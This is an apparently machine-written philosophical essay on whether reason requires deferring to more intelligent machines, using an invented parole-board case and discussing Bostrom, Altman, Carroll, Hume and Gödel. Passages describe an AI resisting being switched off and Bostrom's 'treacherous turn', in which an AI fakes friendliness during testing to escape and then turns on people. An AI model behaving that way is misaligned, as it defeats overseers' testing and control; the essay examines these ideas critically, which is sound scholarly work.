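# Intuition, Formal Reasoning and the Argument That Reason Requires Deferring to Machines

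## Writing the argument out as premises

A deference argument is an argument that people should adopt a machine's answers, or let the machine decide, because it is more intelligent than they are. To defer is to believe or do what a source says because the source says it, as patients ordinarily do when they take a pill on a doctor's word without knowing how it works. Philosophers who study knowledge have long asked when one person should defer to another, and some now ask the same about artificial intelligence (AI). The most ambitious form of the argument is that reason itself requires deference, so anyone who admits that the machine is more likely to be right but doesn't defer to it is being irrational.

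A parole board decides whether prisoners may leave prison before their sentences end. Suppose an official tells its members that a new computer system predicts reoffending better than they do, so refusing to follow it would be irrational. In this invented example, the system forecast 70 out of 100 past cases correctly and the board 60. The members would now like to release a prisoner, but the system predicts that he will reoffend. Does reason require them to change their minds about him? Does it require them to keep him in prison?

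### Bostrom's principle

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a fuller and more careful version of the official's argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he proposed a "principle of epistemic deference." ("Epistemic" means relating to knowledge and belief.) He defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in virtually every field of interest. He wrote that its beliefs are "probably, on most topics" more likely to be true than human beliefs, and that people should therefore defer to its opinion whenever feasible.

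There is a gap at "therefore". That one party is more likely to be right is a claim about how things are, and that another party should defer is a claim about what to do. Philosophers discussing the principle have filled the gap with a general premise, which turns it into a short argument:

1. A superintelligence's beliefs are more likely than human beliefs to be true.
2. If something's beliefs are more likely than human beliefs to be true on most topics, people should defer to its opinion.
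3. So people should defer to the superintelligence's opinion.

Bostrom wanted the principle for the problem of choosing a superintelligence's final goal. He thought that even if engineers could give it any goal they liked, they would very probably choose badly. No ethical theory commands a majority among philosophers, so most philosophers must be wrong about ethics, and earlier ages held moral beliefs that now look appalling. Engineers who built current moral beliefs into a very powerful machine might make the errors in those beliefs permanent. To avoid this, Bostrom suggested giving the machine an abstract standard and leaving it to work out what the standard requires in detail, an approach he called indirect normativity. His main example is a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. The machine would act on what humanity would wish if people knew more, thought faster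 and were more the people they wished to be, but only where those wishes agreed.

So the machine's superior intellect would help people find out what they value. This would give the machine a large role, but Bostrom set limits. In a note, he exempted from deference any topic on which people have good reason to think their own beliefs are more accurate, such as what a person is thinking at a given moment, if the machine cannot scan her brain. He added that the exemption could be dropped if the superintelligence knew people's opinions, since it could then judge when to trust them. He left open, as a design question, whether people should review the machine's plans before it carries them out.

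Bostrom also hesitated over a machine whose only goal was to do what is morally right. If morality required the greatest possible balance of pleasure over suffering, such a machine might convert everything within reach, including people, into whatever produces pleasure most efficiently. He said he would be inclined to hold back one galaxy for humanity, so he evidently did not think that being right about morality was enough to justify letting a machine act without limits.

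Bostrom's principle is also limited because it concerns a future machine that is more intelligent than people by definition. Anyone who applies it to a system that a ministry can buy has to show that the system is more intelligent than people.

People also drop the hedges when they repeat the principle. The entry on it at the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, says that a superintelligence's beliefs are more likely to be true, and omits "probably" and "most topics". Without those words, the principle covers every question anyone might ask the machine, including the ones it is bad at answering.

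### A president who cannot do better

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, described what following such a principle might look like in government. At a conference on bank regulation in Washington on 22 July 2025, an audience member asked what kept him up at night. The Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025) records three worries in his answer. The first two were that a hostile power might get superintelligence first and that people might lose control of an AI that resists being switched off. The third was that AI systems might "accidentally take over the world", with no malice on anyone's part, because people come to rely on systems that are much smarter than they are and that they cannot really understand.

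Altman's remark about the president expresses that last worry. He asked what would happen if the president of the United States "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" and cannot really understand it either. ("ChatGPT-7" stood for some later version of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT.) He also asked what would happen if he himself could do no better than to put it in charge of OpenAI. He allowed that handing over "might be the right decision in any individual case", but he feared that, through many such decisions, society would move much of its decision-making to a system it does not fully understand.

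It would be a mistake to quote Altman as an advocate of government by chatbot, but he conceded most of what such an advocate would need. He told the same audience that in chess, a human working with a computer had for a while beaten either alone, until computers became so strong that the human only made things worse. He also called ChatGPT a better diagnostician than most doctors, though he offered no evidence beyond stories on the internet, and then said that he did not want to entrust his medical fate to it without a human doctor involved. Someone can grant that the machine is the better judge and still not want it to make the final decision. Much of the dispute over a deference argument is about whether that reluctance is wise or squeamish.

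Other cases that look like deference are much milder. In an opinion piece for The Washington Times (2025), Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute connected Altman's worry with the Swedish prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, who had said that he often used AI tools for a second opinion. Kendal called this outsourcing part of Kristersson's decision-making, which seems too strong. A politician who asks for a second opinion, and asks whether he should think the complete opposite, is consulting another source without committing himself to believe it, still less to obey it. Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit* includes a question about when a president will no longer be able to do the job without heavy use of AI. Depending on a tool in this way, as presidents already depend on telephones, does not amount to deferring to it either.

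### The four premises

Bostrom's principle packs several claims together. "More likely to be true" follows from the machine's intelligence only if intelligence carries over to the topic in question, and "defer" can mean believing an answer or handing over a decision. Spread out, the argument has four premises:

- Ability premise: the machine is more intelligent than the people concerned.
- Transfer premise: what is more intelligent is more likely to be right on the question at hand.
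- Belief premise: whoever is less likely to be right should adopt the answer of whoever is more likely to be right.
- Decision premise: whoever is more likely to be right should make the decision.

The ability and transfer premises together imply that the machine is more likely than the people to be right on the question at hand. With the belief premise added, it follows that the people should adopt the machine's answer. The conclusion "let it decide" also requires the decision premise, because a board could accept the other three, come to believe that the prisoner will reoffend, and still hold that the choice about his release belongs to the board.

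The decision premise doesn't logically depend on the belief premise, since both start from the same intermediate result. In practice, people tend to reach the larger conclusion through the smaller one, reasoning that because the machine is right, they should stand aside. Writing the premises separately lets a reader accept one and reject the other.

The belief premise is stronger than it may look, because it requires adopting an answer, not just taking it into account. A board member who shifts some way towards the system's forecast because of its record has given the forecast weight, but she has not yet adopted it. Some philosophers do defend something this strong for certain machines. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) introduces the view that the outputs of sufficiently reliable AI systems should replace a user's own reasons and not merely supplement them.

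The official started partway through the argument. If the system really has forecast 70 cases in 100 correctly against the board's 60, the members can accept that it is more likely to be right about reoffending without having any view on its intelligence. A record can therefore replace the ability and transfer premises, but an official who has no record and argues from the system's intelligence needs both.

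### What it takes for a conclusion to follow

In logic, an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are all true. A valid argument can still have a false conclusion. For example, one could argue that every machine that beats a world chess champion forecasts crime better than a judge, that IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the champion Garry Kasparov, and that Deep Blue therefore forecasts crime better than a judge. This argument is valid but unsound, because its first premise is false.

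Validity also requires words to keep the same meaning throughout the argument. The system predicts whether this man will reoffend, but the board has to decide whether he should go free. If "right" means right about the forecast in the transfer premise and right about the release in the decision premise, the argument is invalid, even if each line sounds plausible on its own.

Even if the official repairs that and the argument is valid, its validity alone does not force anyone to accept the conclusion. It only rules out accepting every premise while denying the conclusion. A board member who finds the conclusion unbelievable can rationally give up a premise, though she owes some account of which one and why. "Reason requires you to follow the system" therefore applies only to people who already hold the premises or have good enough grounds to hold them.

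Some of the prestige of machine answers comes from formal reasoning, which seems to leave no such room for choice. Formal reasoning derives conclusions by explicit rules that anyone can check step by step without using judgement. It starts from axioms, which are statements accepted without proof in a given system, and applies rules of inference, which specify what conclusions may be drawn from which statements.

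A small piece of arithmetic has all three. Write S(n) for the number after n, so that 1 is S(0) and 2 is S(1). Take two axioms:

n + 0 = n

n + S(m) = S(n + m)

The only rule of inference needed is that equals may replace equals. Then:

1 + 1 = 1 + S(0) = S(1 + 0) = S(1) = 2

A very simple program, or a clerk who had no idea what numbers are, could check each step against the axioms, the definitions and the rule.

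The deference argument can use rules just as strict. One of the most common lets us conclude "B" from "if A, then B" and "A". Here the first premise is that if the system is more likely to be right, the board should adopt its answer. The second is that the system is more likely to be right. It follows that the board should adopt its answer. The inference is valid, but it gives no support to the first premise, which is the one anyone who disagrees with the official will question.

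### Two things called intuition

People who resist a deference argument often appeal to intuition, and the word covers two quite different things.

In one sense of the word, a person has an intuition when a claim seems true to them without their inferring it from anything else. For example, it seems wrong to imprison a man for his brother's crime, and hardly anyone reasons their way to that view. Altman's reaction to people who let an AI run their lives is similar. He said that even if the advice were better than any human therapist's, living that way "feels bad and dangerous".

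The other is trained judgement, which is fast recognition learned from many cases, often for reasons the person cannot state. A chess master sees a strong move before she calculates anything. A board member who has sat through hundreds of hearings senses that a prisoner has rehearsed his remorse, but cannot say why he thinks so.

The official's figures bear on these differently. If the member's sense about rehearsed remorse is really a forecast about reoffending, it can be checked against what prisoners do after release, and the system's 70 out of 100 is a serious challenge to it. If he is moved instead by the conviction that nobody should stay in prison for reasons no one can explain to them, a better forecasting record is not evidence against him. That conviction may still be mistaken, but showing this would take a different argument.

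### Matching premises to tests

Each premise calls for its own kind of evidence, and a good score on one does not carry over to the next.

| Premise | What the board has to find out | Step |
|---|---|---|
| Ability | What "more intelligent" means for this system, and what measurements support it | Testing the claim that the machine is more intelligent |
| Transfer | How often the system is right on this kind of question compared with the board, which is where research on parole and prediction comes in | Testing the machine's record on the question at hand |
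| Belief | Whether the forecast should replace the members' own reasons or join them | Deciding how much weight the machine's answer gets |
| Decision | Whether being right more often gives anyone a claim to decide | Deciding who should make the decision |

The belief and decision premises both contain the word "should", and a count of correct forecasts cannot by itself establish what anyone should believe or decide. An official who defends either premise will have to give a further reason, and the board can then ask what supports that reason.

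## Finding where the reasons stop

If the board can always ask what supports the official's latest reason, does every rational argument ultimately depend on something nobody has proved?

Every completed argument uses at least one rule of inference without proving it, and almost always at least one unproven premise. A proof of "if it rains, it rains" needs no premises, but it still needs a rule. The unproven part need not be a guess, because a claim can have a great deal in its favour without having a proof. Philosophers have disagreed since antiquity about what can count in favour of such a claim.

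### Endless, circular or unsupported

In *Posterior Analytics*, Aristotle described two parties who both thought that understanding comes only from demonstration, meaning proof from things already understood. One party concluded that nobody understands anything. It argued that a series of proofs either never ends, in which case nobody can go through it, or stops at unproved principles, which nobody can know. The other party held that people can prove everything, because proofs may run in a circle. Aristotle rejected circular proofs because a proof must start from something more familiar than its conclusion, and a claim can't be more familiar than itself. He agreed that an endless series can't produce understanding, and concluded that some understanding doesn't come from demonstration.

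The Greek sceptic Sextus Empiricus probably lived in the second or third century CE, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014). In his *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, he used the same options to argue for suspending judgement. He argued that a person defending a disputed claim will give reasons without end, argue in a circle, or assume something. If they assume something, Sextus replied, a person who assumes the opposite deserves just as much belief. He added that if assuming helps to prove things, one might as well assume the conclusion.

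Suppose a board member asks why she should trust the parole system's forecasts. The official might say the system is accurate because its makers tested it, that the test was sound because a statistician approved it, and so on for as long as she keeps asking. He might instead say the forecasts are right because the system is accurate, and the system is accurate because its forecasts are right. Or he might insist that the system just is accurate. All three answers sound bad, but each kind has a serious theory behind it.

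### Infinitism, coherentism and foundationalism

Infinitists hold that a well-supported belief needs an endless series of reasons, none of them repeated. The view's best-known defender, Peter Klein, concedes in *Human knowledge and the infinite progress of reasoning* (2006) that nobody ever recites such a series: "We get tired. We have to eat." He requires only that a further reason be available when one is needed, as money in a bank account is available before anyone withdraws it.

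That deals fairly well with the complaint that finite minds cannot hold infinitely many reasons. A harder problem is that endless series are cheap. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinitism in Epistemology* gives a recipe for producing them. Take any claim P, choose some other claims Q and R, and write:

Q, and if Q then P

R, and if R then (Q, and if Q then P)

Each line supports the one before it, and the series can go on for ever. But the same method works with "not P" in place of P, so one could construct an endless series for "this prisoner will reoffend" and another for "he won't". Klein answers that a proper account of which reasons are available to a person will rule one of them out. Perhaps it will, but then the justification comes from availability rather than length, and critics suspect that whatever separates the good series from the bad would also have been enough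 to support a finite series.

In the version of coherentism that people defend, support doesn't have to run in a line from one belief to the next. Beliefs support one another by fitting together, much as several witnesses who agree can settle a case that none of them could settle alone. The strongest objection is that beliefs can fit together well and still have little to do with the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* adds that for each coherent system there are conceivably others, equally coherent, that contradict it. Suppose a prisoner's file, a psychologist's report and the system's forecast all agree that he is dangerous. Their agreement is strong evidence only if the psychologist and the system did not both rely on the same careless entry in the file, and the board can't tell whether they did from the agreement alone.

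Foundationalism is Aristotle's answer and still the most widely held. Its defenders say that some beliefs have support that doesn't come from other beliefs, and that all the rest depend on these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Foundationalist Theories of Epistemic Justification* gives examples such as a person's belief that she has a headache, or that black is not white. She doesn't seem to have inferred either from other beliefs.

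Klein attacks this view with an imagined conversation. Fred the foundationalist stops at a belief he calls basic because it has some special feature, such as being a report of his own sensations. Sally the sceptic asks whether beliefs with that feature are likely to be true. If Fred says no, or that it could go either way, stopping there looks arbitrary. If he says yes, he has given another reason and hasn't stopped after all. To show that Fred must say yes, Klein invents a "Wednesday foundationalist", who treats every belief he acquires on a Wednesday as basic. This is silly because nobody thinks Wednesday's beliefs are especially likely to be true.

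Many foundationalists would reply that Sally has changed the subject, because someone can have good grounds for a belief without having good grounds for the claim that she has them. A child can know that her head hurts without any theory of why such beliefs tend to be right. This seems correct about headaches, but it helps less when an official wants other people to rely on his premise, since he owes them grounds they can examine.

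The theories differ on what lies behind the last reason a person gives, but none of them requires a person to give reasons forever. A board therefore can't dismiss the official's argument merely because its reasons stop somewhere. It has to consider whether there is any objection to stopping at that particular point.

### What the Tortoise would not accept

The regress so far has concerned premises. Lewis Carroll, the Oxford mathematician who wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, found another one in the step from premises to conclusion. He published it in the journal *Mind* in 1895 as a comic dialogue, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Abeles and Moktefi (2017) note that the piece drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers of logic now consider it a classic.

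In the dialogue, Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, the Tortoise has Achilles write down a small piece of Euclid's geometry. Slightly simplified, it reads:

A. Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.

B. The two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

Z. The two sides of this triangle are equal to each other.

They agree that Z follows from A and B. The Tortoise then points out that a reader might accept A and B without accepting that if they are true, Z must be true. He asks Achilles to treat him as such a reader and to force him, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks him to grant the missing link:

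C. If A and B are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise is happy to grant it, as soon as Achilles has written it in his notebook. Achilles now expects to win, because anyone who accepts A, B and C must surely accept Z. The Tortoise asks why he must. Achilles answers that if all three are true then Z must be true, and the Tortoise observes that this is one more "if" statement, which he might also fail to see. Achilles has to ask for that one as well:

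D. If A and B and C are true, Z must be true.

The Tortoise grants D and still won't accept Z. Achilles warns him that Logic will "take you by the throat" and tell him that he has no choice. The Tortoise replies that anything Logic is good enough to tell him is worth writing down, and so they add:

E. If A and B and C and D are true, Z must be true.

When the narrator returns months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps so far, with several million to come.

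Each new line links the earlier lines to Z, but not the longer list that now includes the new line. The Tortoise therefore keeps accepting statements without getting closer to Z. He needs to infer Z from A and B, which is different from accepting another statement. The philosopher Peter Winch, quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*, concluded that learning to infer "is learning to do something". Achilles goes wrong by treating C as something the Tortoise must grant before Z follows, when Z already follows from A and B.

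The same holds for the arithmetic proof that 1 + 1 = 2, which used the rule that equals may replace equals. A clerk could write that rule down as a third axiom, but without a rule for applying his axioms, he still could not derive the sum.

A similar regress threatens people who reason from evidence. Someone who predicts an early death from a short line on a man's palm needs grounds for thinking that palm lines have anything to do with death. But if every link between evidence and conclusion needs separate grounds, and those grounds must also be inferred, each inference adds a new link that needs grounds of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the result as an infinite number of infinitely long chains of reasoning. At some point a person has to see that one thing supports another, or reason as if it does.

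An official who meets resistance may be tempted to add "and reason requires you to accept this", which amounts to line C in Carroll's dialogue. But if a board member accepts every premise and sees that the conclusion follows, yet refuses it because nobody can make her accept it, she is not reasoning, and the dialogue does not justify her refusal.

### Hume and the next hundred cases

Unlike the Tortoise's example, an argument from a track record isn't valid, because the system could have been right in 70 of the last 100 cases and still be wrong in every one of the next 100.

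The Scottish philosopher David Hume asked in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) what justifies inferences from experience. All of them assume that cases people haven't observed will resemble the ones they have. Logic alone can't prove this, since there is no contradiction in supposing that the course of nature will change. Experience can't prove it either. Arguing that the future will resemble the past because it always has assumes what it is meant to prove. Hume concluded that people make these inferences out of habit, and he didn't suggest that they stop making them.

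One reply is that people should rely on past success because they have no better option. Tim Huegerich (2025) defends this reply in *A pragmatic justification for predictive methods*, a draft that develops an idea of the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. He argues that for any kind of prediction, either some reliable method exists or none does. If one exists, it must have worked so far, so a method with a perfect record and no equally successful rival is the only known candidate. If none exists, people had no chance of reliable prediction anyway, so they don't lose one by using that method.

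Huegerich also answers a well-known trick, in which someone weighs a dumbbell repeatedly and gets three pounds each time. A joker says it weighs "thrine" pounds, meaning three pounds until 11 p.m. and nine pounds afterwards. Every weighing so far fits both descriptions. Huegerich answers that checking the clock made no difference to any of the successful predictions, so their success can't be credited to it. A sceptic who says the parole system is accurate only until tomorrow is in the same position as the joker, unless he can point to something that will change tomorrow.

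The argument applies less well to a parole board than to a dumbbell. A system that is right 70 times in 100 doesn't have a perfect record, and Huegerich grants that among fallible methods, a reliable one may not have the best record so far, because another may have done better by chance. He also assumes, for the main argument, that people agree about which past cases resemble the new one. The claim that there is nothing to lose is only about accuracy. If nobody can predict reoffending reliably, a man the board keeps in prison because of a worthless forecast still loses his freedom. At most, the argument gives the board a reason to act as if past accuracy will continue, without showing that it will.

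Hume's problem applies to the board as well as the machine, however, because a member's sense of who is dangerous also comes from past cases.

### Starting points that need no proof

Some philosophers accept that reasons run out and don't consider this a defect. In notes from the end of his life, published as *On Certainty* (1969), Ludwig Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to the hinges on which a door turns, because people can raise doubts only if they hold some things fixed. A clerk who checks last year's parole decisions takes it for granted that the world existed last year. If he doubted that, he would have nothing to check the decisions against. What people hold fixed can change. Klein remarks that "I have never been on the moon" needed no reasons when Wittgenstein was writing, but that it's easy to imagine circumstances in which someone would have to give them.

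Crispin Wright, in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004), tried to set out when this kind of trust is legitimate. Roughly, people are entitled to rely on a presupposition of an inquiry if they have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to support it would depend on further presuppositions that are no more secure. One worry is that this makes trust reasonable without making the presupposition more likely to be true.

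Paul Boghossian, in *Blind Reasoning* (2003), defended unproven rules instead of unproven propositions. If people had to justify their most basic rules before using them, they would need those same rules to construct the justification. So some reasoning must be "blind" and yet justified. Boghossian suggested that being disposed to infer B from "if A, then B" and "A" is part of having the concept "if". But people can also build bad inferences into concepts. Understanding a slur that invites its users to infer from a man's nationality that he is cruel wouldn't entitle anyone to make that inference. Boghossian therefore has to exclude defective concepts, and it is hard to say which ones are defective without relying on the reasoning he set out to defend.

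Even if these replies succeed, they don't help the official much. Wright's conditions may cover trust in memory, or the assumption that nature has some regularity, but they don't cover the claim that this system forecasts better than this board. The members can check that claim against records that are more secure than the claim is.

### Tracing the parole argument back

The table sets out the official's argument in the invented example, with the answers he could give if the board kept asking why.

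| What the official claims | What he can offer in support | Where his answers stop |
|---|---|---|
| The system has been right more often than the board | 70 correct forecasts in 100, against 60 | Trust in records, memory and counting |
| It will go on being right more often | Its past accuracy | The assumption that new cases will resemble old ones |
| This prisoner resembles the prisoners in the old cases | His age, offence and history | A judgement about which resemblances matter |
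| The board should adopt the answer of whoever is more likely to be right | The aim of having true beliefs | A principle about what people ought to believe |
| Whoever is more likely to be right should make the decision | The hope of fewer mistakes | A principle about who ought to decide |
| The conclusion follows from all this | Nothing that would move the Tortoise | A rule of inference |

The member who disagrees with the official also relies on memory, past experience and ordinary rules of inference, so she can hardly object that he does. She can dispute whether this man resembles the 100 prisoners, and evidence bears on that question. If all of them were under thirty and this man is sixty, the official needs to explain why the comparison still holds. Evidence of that kind can't settle the belief and decision premises.

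### "Your case rests on intuition, mine on logic"

People who argue for deference sometimes say this, but the table shows what is wrong with it. If the official stops at the belief premise and says it is just obvious, he is relying on an intuition too.

His opponent, meanwhile, can have as much logic as she likes:

1. Nobody should stay in prison for reasons that no one can explain to him.
2. No one can explain the system's forecast to this prisoner.
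3. So this prisoner should not stay in prison because of the forecast.

This argument is as valid as any the official has given, and both rest on premises that someone could deny. Mathematicians are in a similar position when they have to choose axioms at the start of a proof. The official could still have the better case if his premises have more support than hers, but he would have to show that they do. Perhaps he could test both principles against particular cases and revise whichever proves less convincing, which philosophers call reflective equilibrium.

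### "Everything rests on faith, so all premises are equal"

The opposite mistake is to conclude that because all arguments have unproven starting points, all starting points are equally good. A board member might dismiss the system's record this way, by saying that she has faith in her instincts just as the official has faith in his machine.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because two claims can both lack proof and still differ in how much support they have. "The clerk copied the court records correctly" and "the clerk forged every one of them" both lack a strict proof, but the board would need very unusual evidence to treat them alike. People can check what follows from a premise even when they can't derive the premise from anything deeper, and a premise loses support when its predictions fail. If all unproven starting points were equal, the starting point of Klein's Wednesday foundationalist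 would be as good as anybody's.

The slogan also applies to itself. If every premise is as good as its opposite, the member has no reason to prefer the premise that all premises are equal over the premise that some are better than others.

Sextus Empiricus had an earlier version of this thought, but unlike the member, he concluded that when opposing assumptions are equally credible, people should suspend judgement about both. That would give her no more reason to trust her instincts than the machine. It also wouldn't settle what to do with the prisoner, since he stays in his cell if the board doesn't decide.

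Sextus is right about a narrower case. If the official asserts that the more accurate party should decide and gives no reason for it, a member may deny it with equal authority. But this objection applies only to that one unsupported assertion, and the official can answer it by giving a reason.

### Using your judgement to set it aside

Deferring to a machine can look self-undermining. A person defers because she distrusts her own judgement, but she needs it to pick the machine, assess its record and understand its answers. If her judgement is as poor as she thinks, it is unclear why she should trust it about the machine.

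The usual reply, and a good one, is that people can distrust their judgment on one subject without distrusting it on others. Someone who is bad at long division can check a calculator on sums she can do in her head and then trust it with the rest. Board members can likewise be poor at predicting who will reoffend but competent at counting how many predictions came true, so they can doubt the first ability and still use the second to choose the system.

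Nor does some doubt about the choice make deference pointless. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the members are 90 per cent sure they have assessed the system correctly. If they have, it is right 70 times in 100. If they have botched the assessment, it does no better than tossing a coin. The accuracy they should expect is:

0.9 × 0.70 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.68

This is still better than the board's own 60 in 100. The advantage disappears only when the members' confidence in their assessment falls to one half, since 0.5 × 0.70 + 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.60.

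It would also be unfair to criticise them for using human judgement to assess human judgement. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* describes William Alston's argument that people cannot show that their basic sources of belief, such as perception, memory and reasoning, are reliable without relying on those same sources. If this circularity undermined deference, it would undermine everyone else's confidence too, including that of people who refuse to defer.

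The charge is stronger against deference on every subject. A person who accepts the unhedged version of Bostrom's principle distrusts her judgement not only about crime or medicine but also about which machines are reliable and whether deference is wise. She can't then claim to be competent to answer those last two questions, which she needs to answer in order to defer. She could exempt them, but the principle would no longer be universal, and she would need to explain why she exempts only those questions.

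### When distrust spreads

Distrust can spread beyond where it began, and the legal scholar John Danaher described one way this can happen in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*, a paper about Bostrom's arguments for the danger of superintelligence. Sceptical theists are religious believers who answer a common argument against God's existence. According to that argument, some suffering, such as that of a deer dying alone in a forest fire, seems to serve no purpose and so probably serves none, and a perfectly good and powerful God would not allow such suffering. Sceptical theists reject the inference from "seems" to "probably". They say humans understand so little that the goods and evils they know of may not be representative of all there are, and that God may have reasons beyond their grasp.

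Critics object that this humility is hard to limit. Suppose a believer finds a child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. If terrible suffering may always serve a purpose she cannot see, how does she know she should step in? Some critics add that if God's reasons are so far beyond us, we can't tell whether God is lying. Sceptical theists have replies, and Danaher doesn't say whether they succeed.

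He finds the same pattern in Bostrom. People who are less worried about superintelligence propose keeping an AI in a closed environment, testing it many times, and releasing it only if it behaves well. Bostrom answers that an AI with hostile goals might behave well to get out, then turn on people once they can't stop it. Bostrom calls this the treacherous turn, and it means we can't infer that a machine is friendly from the fact that it seems friendly. Sceptical theists argue in the same way that we can't infer that suffering is pointless from the fact that it seems pointless. Both arguments rest on the idea that a far greater intelligence may have plans we cannot follow.

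Danaher says that the damage is more limited here, because the treacherous turn casts doubt only on what people infer about AI, whereas belief in God affects how a believer sees almost everything. But he thinks the doubt could be paralysing within that area. An AI that can fake friendliness can also fake stupidity, so for all anyone knows a dangerous one already exists. Danaher sees two possible conclusions. The suspicions may be absurd, in which case Bostrom should drop or revise the idea. Or they may be right, in which case people should be even more alarmed than Bostrom is and stop AI research altogether. Danaher doesn't choose between these, but he wants people in the debate to settle how seriously to take scenarios that are merely possible.

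To support the first lesson, Danaher compares the treacherous turn to Hume's doubt about induction, applied only to machines. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. Hume gave no particular reason to expect that the sun won't rise, but Bostrom gives a reason to discount good behaviour in a test. A machine that knows about the test and wants to be released would behave well whatever its goals.

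Danaher was writing about danger, but his comparison also raises a problem for deference. People who argue that we should adopt a superintelligence's answers because it thinks in ways we can't follow usually give two incompatible accounts of our abilities. They say we are too limited to judge its reasoning, but assume we can tell from its behaviour that it is honest with us. Bostrom's principle concerns what the machine believes, but people hear only what it reports, which could differ from its beliefs even if those were nearly all true.

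Whether distrust of one human judgment should extend to others depends on the reason for it. If the board has been right in only 60 cases out of 100, that is a reason to doubt its forecasts but not its ability to count. The claim that human minds are too limited to understand what the machine understands also casts doubt on the tests people design for the machine, and on their sense that its advice is working out well in the long run. The parole official needs only the first reason. If his system just combines facts about a prisoner into a forecast, and has no goals that a false forecast would serve, the possibility of a treacherous turn gives the board no reason to disregard the system's record.

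## Deciding what formal proof can settle

Any track record, including the parole system's, leaves some doubt about the next case, but a mathematical proof seems to leave none, and machines now produce proofs. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 that bears on how prime numbers are distributed. He found it with the company's AI model, Claude. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, the proof takes up about 17 million lines of code, more than any human can digest. A day later the maintainers of Lean, the language he wrote it in, declared full confidence in the proof.

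Someone arguing for deference could ask why a parole board should insist on explanations if mathematicians accept a proof they can't read.

A formal proof removes the need to trust whoever produced it, because the reader can check every line. It makes no difference whether a genius, a liar or a child copying symbols wrote the short derivation of 1 + 1 = 2. The reader still relies on the axioms and the rules of inference, and a century ago David Hilbert hoped to secure those as well.

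### Hilbert's aim and Gödel's theorems

By 1900 mathematicians relied heavily on infinite sets, and they soon found that careless reasoning about sets led to contradictions. Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. If this set is a member of itself, it isn't, and if it isn't, it is.

In the 1920s Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of his time, proposed a way to protect mathematics from contradiction permanently. Mathematicians would write out their axioms and rules as a formal system and then prove the system consistent, meaning that no one could derive both a statement and its denial from it. This looked feasible because a derivation is a finite string of symbols, even when its subject is infinite. Hilbert wanted to reason about those strings by methods so elementary that even people who distrusted infinite sets would accept them.

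He also believed that mathematicians could answer every mathematical question, and said so in a famous speech in Königsberg on 8 September 1930. The day before, at another meeting in the same city, the 24-year-old Kurt Gödel had mentioned a result that ruled this out for any single formal system. He published two theorems the following year. In their modern form:

- First incompleteness theorem: let F be a consistent formal system whose axioms a computer program could list, and which proves a certain amount of the arithmetic of addition and multiplication. Then there is an arithmetical statement that F neither proves nor disproves.
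- Second incompleteness theorem: let F meet the same conditions and also prove certain basic facts about its own proofs, as the usual axioms of arithmetic do. Then F does not prove the arithmetical statement that expresses F's consistency.

(Gödel's own version of the first theorem assumed slightly more than consistency. J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

Gödel gave every statement and every proof a code number, so that "this is a proof of that" became a relation between numbers. He then constructed a statement G that amounts to "F does not prove G". Suppose F did prove G. That proof would have a code number, and F could prove by calculation that the number codes a proof of G. F would therefore also prove the denial of G, which would make F inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it doesn't prove G, which means G is true.

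The second theorem follows because F can carry out the reasoning in the last paragraph, and so proves "if F is consistent, then G". If F also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent F can't do.

The incompleteness theorems apply only to systems that meet certain conditions. Mojżesz Presburger showed in 1929 that a system of arithmetic with addition but no multiplication can prove or disprove every statement in its language. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom would also leave nothing undecided, but no program could list those axioms. The theorems also don't show that some truths are beyond all proof. A stronger system can prove statements that one system leaves undecided, though it will have undecided statements of its own.

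Most logicians think the second theorem defeated Hilbert's plan as he conceived it, since if ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, more elementary methods can't prove it either. Gerhard Gentzen did prove arithmetic consistent in 1936, but he needed a principle that arithmetic itself can't prove. Anyone worried about the axioms would then have to ask whether Gentzen's principle can be trusted.

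### How mathematicians defend an axiom

In *What Is Cantor's Continuum Problem?* (1947, expanded in 1964), Gödel described two ways mathematicians could defend an axiom. It may seem evident to anyone who understands its concepts, or it may have such useful consequences that people accept it much as they accept a successful theory in physics. The philosopher Penelope Maddy called these intrinsic and extrinsic justifications in *Believing the Axioms* (1988) and found set theorists using both. In *Defending the Axioms* (2011), she gave the extrinsic kind more weight.

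The axiom of choice has been defended in both ways. Under the axiom, for any collection of non-empty sets, no two of which share a member, there is a set containing exactly one member of each. Russell illustrated this with a man who had infinitely many pairs of shoes and of socks. The man can pick one shoe from each pair by a rule, such as "take the left one". No such rule works for the socks, because the two in a pair look alike, but under the axiom a selection still exists.

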